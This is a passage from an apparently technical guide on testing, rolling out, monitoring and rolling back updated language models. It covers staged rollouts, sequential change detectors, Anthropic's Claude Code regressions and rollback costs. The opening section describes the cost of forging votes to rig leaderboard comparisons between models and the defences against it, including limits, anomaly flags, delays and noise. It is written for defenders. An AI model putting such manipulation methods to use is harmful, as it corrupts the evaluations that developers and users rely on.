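A corruption tolerance counts records, and one person can supply many of them. To judge what a tolerance of 231 is worth, the developer needs to know what it would cost someone to forge 232 records. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack with N actions, when each account may take m of them, as

(N/m, rounded up) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of learning to recognise the model

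The last item was about $440 in their experiments, and without any defences it made up nearly the whole cost. If a usable account costs $2, the accounts needed to forge 232 records would cost $10 with a limit of 50 reactions per account and $464 with a limit of one.

Such limits also discard genuine evidence. Huang and colleagues suggest setting the limit at, for example, the median of honest users' activity, but up to half of those users would then lose some of their reactions. A developer who already gives each user a single score loses nothing further. Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, but people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. Ignoring repeated prompts would cost an attacker about $2.20 per action, because each new prompt requires a new classifier, but programmers often repeat a request for good reasons.

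The developer can also look for suspicious accounts. Huang and colleagues compared each account's votes with the typical pattern and flagged accounts whose votes would be rare among honest users, using a 1% significance level. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not those who copied the public ranking. It would also flag about 1,500 of every 150,000 honest users. When there are only two versions, the main warning sign is a strong preference for one of them, which real enthusiasts show too. If the developer removes the candidate's keenest supporters but keeps its keenest critics, the comparison will favour the incumbent. Before the test, the developer should therefore set a removal rule that treats both versions alike. A corruption tolerance doesn't cover the mistaken removal of honest users' votes, since Khosravi and Huo leave open the case in which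 somebody suppresses genuine records.

Waiting before counting reactions gives the developer time to find fake accounts and makes it harder for attackers to see the effect of their votes. But a 24-hour delay lasts almost five update cycles, and it also holds back better candidates for that long. The developer could delay only reactions from new accounts, but would then hear less from new users, whose needs may differ.

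Hiding the standings removes the information that makes waiting worthwhile. An attacker who cannot see the wealth has to cast votes on every candidate instead of only the few that come close. But secrecy defeats much of the purpose of a public leaderboard, because people visit it to see the standings. Huang and colleagues tried a compromise, adding random noise to the published ratings so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Adding more noise exposed more attackers but put more models in the wrong order. Secrecy is less of a problem for a developer testing its own updates, since nobody outside needs to see the wealth during the test. The developer can publish the full record after the decision so that reviewers can recalculate the result and its tolerance. Employees may still see or leak the figures, so the developer should set the required tolerance as if the attacker could see them.

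## Watching a promoted model and undoing the change

A candidate model can pass a valid test and still do harm later. A programmer may accept an edit today and discover next month that it broke something, which is too late for a test on a five-hour cycle to detect. The mix of requests may also change after the decision. Once the new model serves everyone, its answers also shape the data used to train its successor. For example, if it asks fewer clarifying questions, that data will contain fewer users' answers to them.

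### Staged rollouts and retained users

In a *staged rollout*, the developer gives the new version to a growing share of users, such as 1%, then 10%, then 50%. The developer can also stop at 99% and leave a random 1% on the old version as a *retained group*. The table assumes a million users a day with one request each, a success rate near 80%, and a single-look test at the 5% level with 80% power.

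| Share of users on the new version | Smallest loss that one day's data can detect | Extra failures that day if the new version is two points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 point | 200 |
| 10% | 0.33 points | 2,000 |
| 50% | 0.2 points | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 19,800 |

The 1% stage can catch gross failures while few users are exposed to them, and the 50% stage measures small differences. Some faults appear only when the model handles a large share of traffic, such as a slower model overloading its servers.

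Keeping a group of users on the old version gives estimates no more precise than those from the 1% stage, but the comparison can run for months and reveal late effects. If the new version is 0.6 points better, keeping 1% of users on the old one causes only about 60 extra failures a day. Those users also supply training data that the new model did not influence.

A model updated every five hours goes through about 144 updates in a month. The developer can measure their combined effect by keeping a group of users on the version from the start of the month. If that group does better than everyone else, the developer can look for the faulty update by binary search, running stored requests through the version halfway along the sequence, then halfway through the remaining half, and so on. Eight comparisons are enough to find it, provided that a single update caused most of the decline.

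### Canary tests at Netflix

Large faults can show up within seconds. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix compares a new release with the existing one on randomly assigned users. One metric is the delay between pressing play and the start of a video. A release can leave the average delay unchanged but make very long delays more common, which matters most to people with slow connections.

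The test therefore compares whole distributions. For every delay x, it estimates the share of videos that start within x on each version, with confidence bands that hold at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm as soon as the new version's band is entirely below the old version's at any x. In one canary test, the p-value fell below 1% after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds.

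In another test, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices. A video that never starts has no delay to measure, so the test compared the time between successful starts and found the fault in 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier single-look tests would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases. A similar check on how often scored records arrive could have caught the broken tool calls that were missing from Cursor's data.

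Lindon and colleagues also let a test end in approval once the bands show that the two distributions differ everywhere by less than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of two percentage points and a 1% error level, their formula implies the test needs at most about 370,000 observations per version. Netflix can collect data quickly, and its app can detect immediately whether a video has started, but a language model's mistake may not be detectable right away.

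### A detector that keeps restarting

After a full rollout, harm can begin at any time, and an ordinary betting test may react very slowly. Suppose the developer keeps running the old version on a sample of inputs, and a gambler bets λ = 0.1 that the promoted model will lose each discordant pair. If the model wins 55% of the first 5,000 pairs, the gambler's wealth falls to about e⁻⁷⁵. If the model then starts losing 55% of pairs, the gambler needs about 15,600 more pairs to bring the wealth up to 20, or more than three and a half days at the earlier rate of 180 discordant pairs an hour.

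Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by adding a new gambler, with a wealth of 1, before every observation. The detector is the total wealth of all the gamblers:

M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1), with M_0 = 0

Here L_n is the factor by which observation n multiplies each gambler's wealth, and it measures the evidence against "no harm". In this example, it is 1.1 when the promoted model loses a pair and 0.9 when it wins. If the first three results are a loss, a win and a loss, the gamblers' total wealth goes from 1.1 to 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89, then to 1.1 × 2.89 = 3.18. By the time harm begins, the earliest gamblers have almost no wealth left, but the newest ones have lost almost nothing. The developer only has to store the current total.

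The alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α. If there is no harm, the expected value of L_n given the past is at most 1, so the gamblers cannot gain on average. Their expected total at the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of gamblers who have arrived, which equals the average number of observations before a false alarm. That average must be at least 1/α because the total at the alarm is at least 1/α.

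The proof does not require independent observations. A developer who does not know how severe the harm will be can average several detectors with different stakes, and the guarantee still holds. Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball scores, with a threshold of 1,000 games. It detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

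### Average time to a false alarm, or no false alarm at all

A threshold of 20 is far too low for this detector. It guarantees an average of at least 20 pairs before a false alarm, which is less than seven minutes at 180 pairs an hour. To guarantee an average of at least 30 days, the threshold must be 129,600. A false alarm could still come early, but by the same argument, the chance of one on the first day is at most 4,320/129,600, or 3.3%.

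Shin and colleagues also describe a stricter guarantee, which limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. Each new gambler starts with less wealth than the one before, and the starting amounts add up to at most 1. If the kth gambler gets 1/[k(k + 1)], a threshold of 20 keeps that probability at or below 5%. But a gambler who arrives after 30 days starts with about one seventeen-billionth, so it takes much longer to reach the threshold.

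The table gives the approximate average time to detect a promoted model that starts losing 55% of discordant pairs.

| Guarantee when there is no harm | Threshold | Harm begins at once | Harm begins after 30 days | Harm begins after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm after 30 days or more on average | 129,600 | 7 hours | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| False alarm after a year or more on average | 1,576,800 | 9 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |
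| At most a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm | 20 | 3 hours | 23 hours | 29 hours |

The lifetime limit suits a short watch after each promotion, when it also finds harm fastest. For months of monitoring, an occasional false alarm is usually acceptable if it means finding harm in seven hours instead of 23.

### Tracking error without the old version

Running an old model indefinitely is expensive, and it may stop working with newer tools. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) instead compare a model's current error rate with the rate measured before deployment. They compute an upper confidence bound on the earlier rate and a lower confidence sequence for the average error rate during deployment. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance.

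In one simulation, 1,000 labelled examples put the upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. A model with a measured error of 10% and a tolerance of five points would then trigger the alarm once the lower bound on its error in use exceeded 17.5%. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The method allows for continuing drift in the data and can use correct labels that arrive late.

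It also does not raise an alarm for harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested an image classifier on handwritten digits that they blurred, shifted or scribbled over. Only the shift consistently raised the error by more than the ten-point tolerance, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently triggered the alarm.

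Like any test of the average so far, this one reacts slowly after a long good record. If the error is 10% for 100,000 requests and then doubles, the average stays below 15% for another 100,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that starting a new test at every observation turns the method into a change detector. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, with this kind of monitoring, the expected delay shrinks as the increase in error grows. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) offers a framework for cases where the developer cannot specify what normal performance looks like. It treats the distributions before and after the change as unknown.

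A rise in error, like a drift alarm, does not show that switching versions would help, so the developer should first run both versions on a sample of recent requests.

### When nobody labels the answers

Often nobody checks whether the model's answers were right. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's error from the input alone. The predictions are poor, so the method uses them only to flag inputs likely to have large errors. It sets the cut-off for flagging on labelled data, then tracks the share of flagged inputs in live use.

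Suppose the method flags 18 of every 100 labelled inputs, 16 correctly and two by mistake. If it later flags 30 of every 100 live inputs, and at most two of those flags are mistakes, then at least 28 of every 100 live inputs have large errors. The guarantee depends on that limit on mistakes. If users start sending long requests that look hard but aren't, mistaken flags become more common and the alarm may be false.

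In tests on four datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler approach, which puts predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Detection was harder on US census data, where models trained on one state in 2014 predicted incomes in other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts in that data, and the simpler approach detected 1%.

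The absence of an alarm from this kind of monitor is therefore weak evidence that the model is working well. The monitor also misses harm that can't be predicted from the input, such as flattery in reply to an ordinary question. The developer must retrain the error predictor for each promoted model, since a new model makes different mistakes. Labelling some answers helps, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops sequential tests that combine labels with predictions.

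Other monitors work on one task at a time. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequential test to stop an agent's run when it seems likely to fail, while limiting the chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded. This can reduce the damage from a bad model, but it does not compare that model with the old one.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained that three separate changes had made the company's coding agent worse for many users.

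| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| New limits on the length of the agent's messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the three changes did not affect the model's weights, so a rule that tests only new weights would have missed all of them. The frozen candidate has to include the prompt, the settings and the code that manages the conversation.

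Anthropic's internal tests of the first change had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the trade worthwhile. Users soon complained. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default. The mistake was in how much loss Anthropic chose to accept, and a change detector can't correct that choice.

The second change was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug deleted it on every turn, so the agent lost the record of why it was doing things. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

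The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The new limits had arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so its users had no earlier period to compare with.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. The changes also affected different users at different times, so the overall pattern looked inconsistent. Keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the 3 March settings would have helped, because their complaint rate would have shown what was normal that month.

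Breaking the results down by type of session would also have helped. Suppose 5% of sessions go idle for an hour, and a bug lowers the success rate in those sessions from 80% to 70%. The overall rate falls by only half a point, which takes about 79,000 sessions per version to detect. Testing the idle sessions separately takes about 4,600 sessions per version, counting those that don't go idle, or 12,600 if the developer divides the 5% significance level among 100 subgroups. The developer can only run this test if someone thinks to group sessions by idle time.

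Anthropic promised broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and *soak periods*, in which a change stays at one stage for a while before it spreads. It also said more staff would use the public version of the product. It did not say how long a soak period would last or what result would stop a rollout. An earlier bug had also lasted for weeks, degrading a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September 2025, according to the company's report quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025).

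### How much evidence a rollback needs

A rollback usually needs less evidence than a promotion, because it returns users to a version with a known record. Suppose the new version's success rate is either 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's or five points lower. On a service with a million requests a day, a mistaken rollback causes about 1,250 extra failures over five hours, while leaving the harmful version in place causes about 10,400. Rolling back is therefore better when the probability of harm exceeds about 11%.

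For a betting test that starts at promotion, lowering the rollback threshold from 20 to 5 cuts the average detection time for a 55% loss rate from over three hours to under two, but raises the permitted chance of a mistaken rollback from 5% to 20%. With 1,750 promotions a year, that could mean up to 350 mistaken rollbacks, which would undo many real improvements. Low thresholds also make it easier for an attacker to force a rollback. A sensible compromise is a low threshold for severe harms and a higher one for small changes in the average score.

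A lifetime error budget for promotions does not cover these mistakes, each of which makes the model worse.

*PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (Xu, 2026) tests an automatic rollback for an agent that edits its own prompt. The system saves the old prompt, keeps the new one for a fixed number of observations, and restores the old one if the average error rises by a set amount. On a task whose rule kept reversing, with 10% of the feedback wrong, this policy was right 83% of the time and made about seven calls to the model that edits the prompt. A policy that tried an edit after any reported error, with no rollback, was right 90% of the time but made about 20 calls.

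Comparing errors before and after an edit is risky with few observations. If the true error rate stays at 30% and the system compares 20 observations from each period, the measured error rate will rise by at least ten percentage points about 30% of the time. The task may also change just after a good edit, and a rollback would then restore an outdated prompt. Running both prompts on the same inputs avoids this second problem.

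### What a rollback cannot restore

Restoring the old version does not recover deleted files, recall messages an agent has sent or reverse decisions people made on its advice. The Claude Code bug probably used up subscribers' usage limits too quickly, and although Anthropic reset those limits, it couldn't give back the time people had lost. Switching back can also be slow. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o.

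The training data are harder to repair. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a fault that lasts 34 days, as the first Claude Code change did, would span about 163 checkpoints, each trained partly on conversations with a faulty predecessor. The developer can go back to the last version before the fault, but that discards every improvement made since. A later checkpoint may still have the fault, even if the developer has corrected its original cause.

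To retrain from a clean starting point, the developer needs to know which version produced each record and which records trained each version. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends logs that show what changed, when and why, who approved it and how it affected the model's behaviour. The paper reviews more than 20 language models built for particular industries and finds that developers rarely turn such practices into a reusable process for updates.
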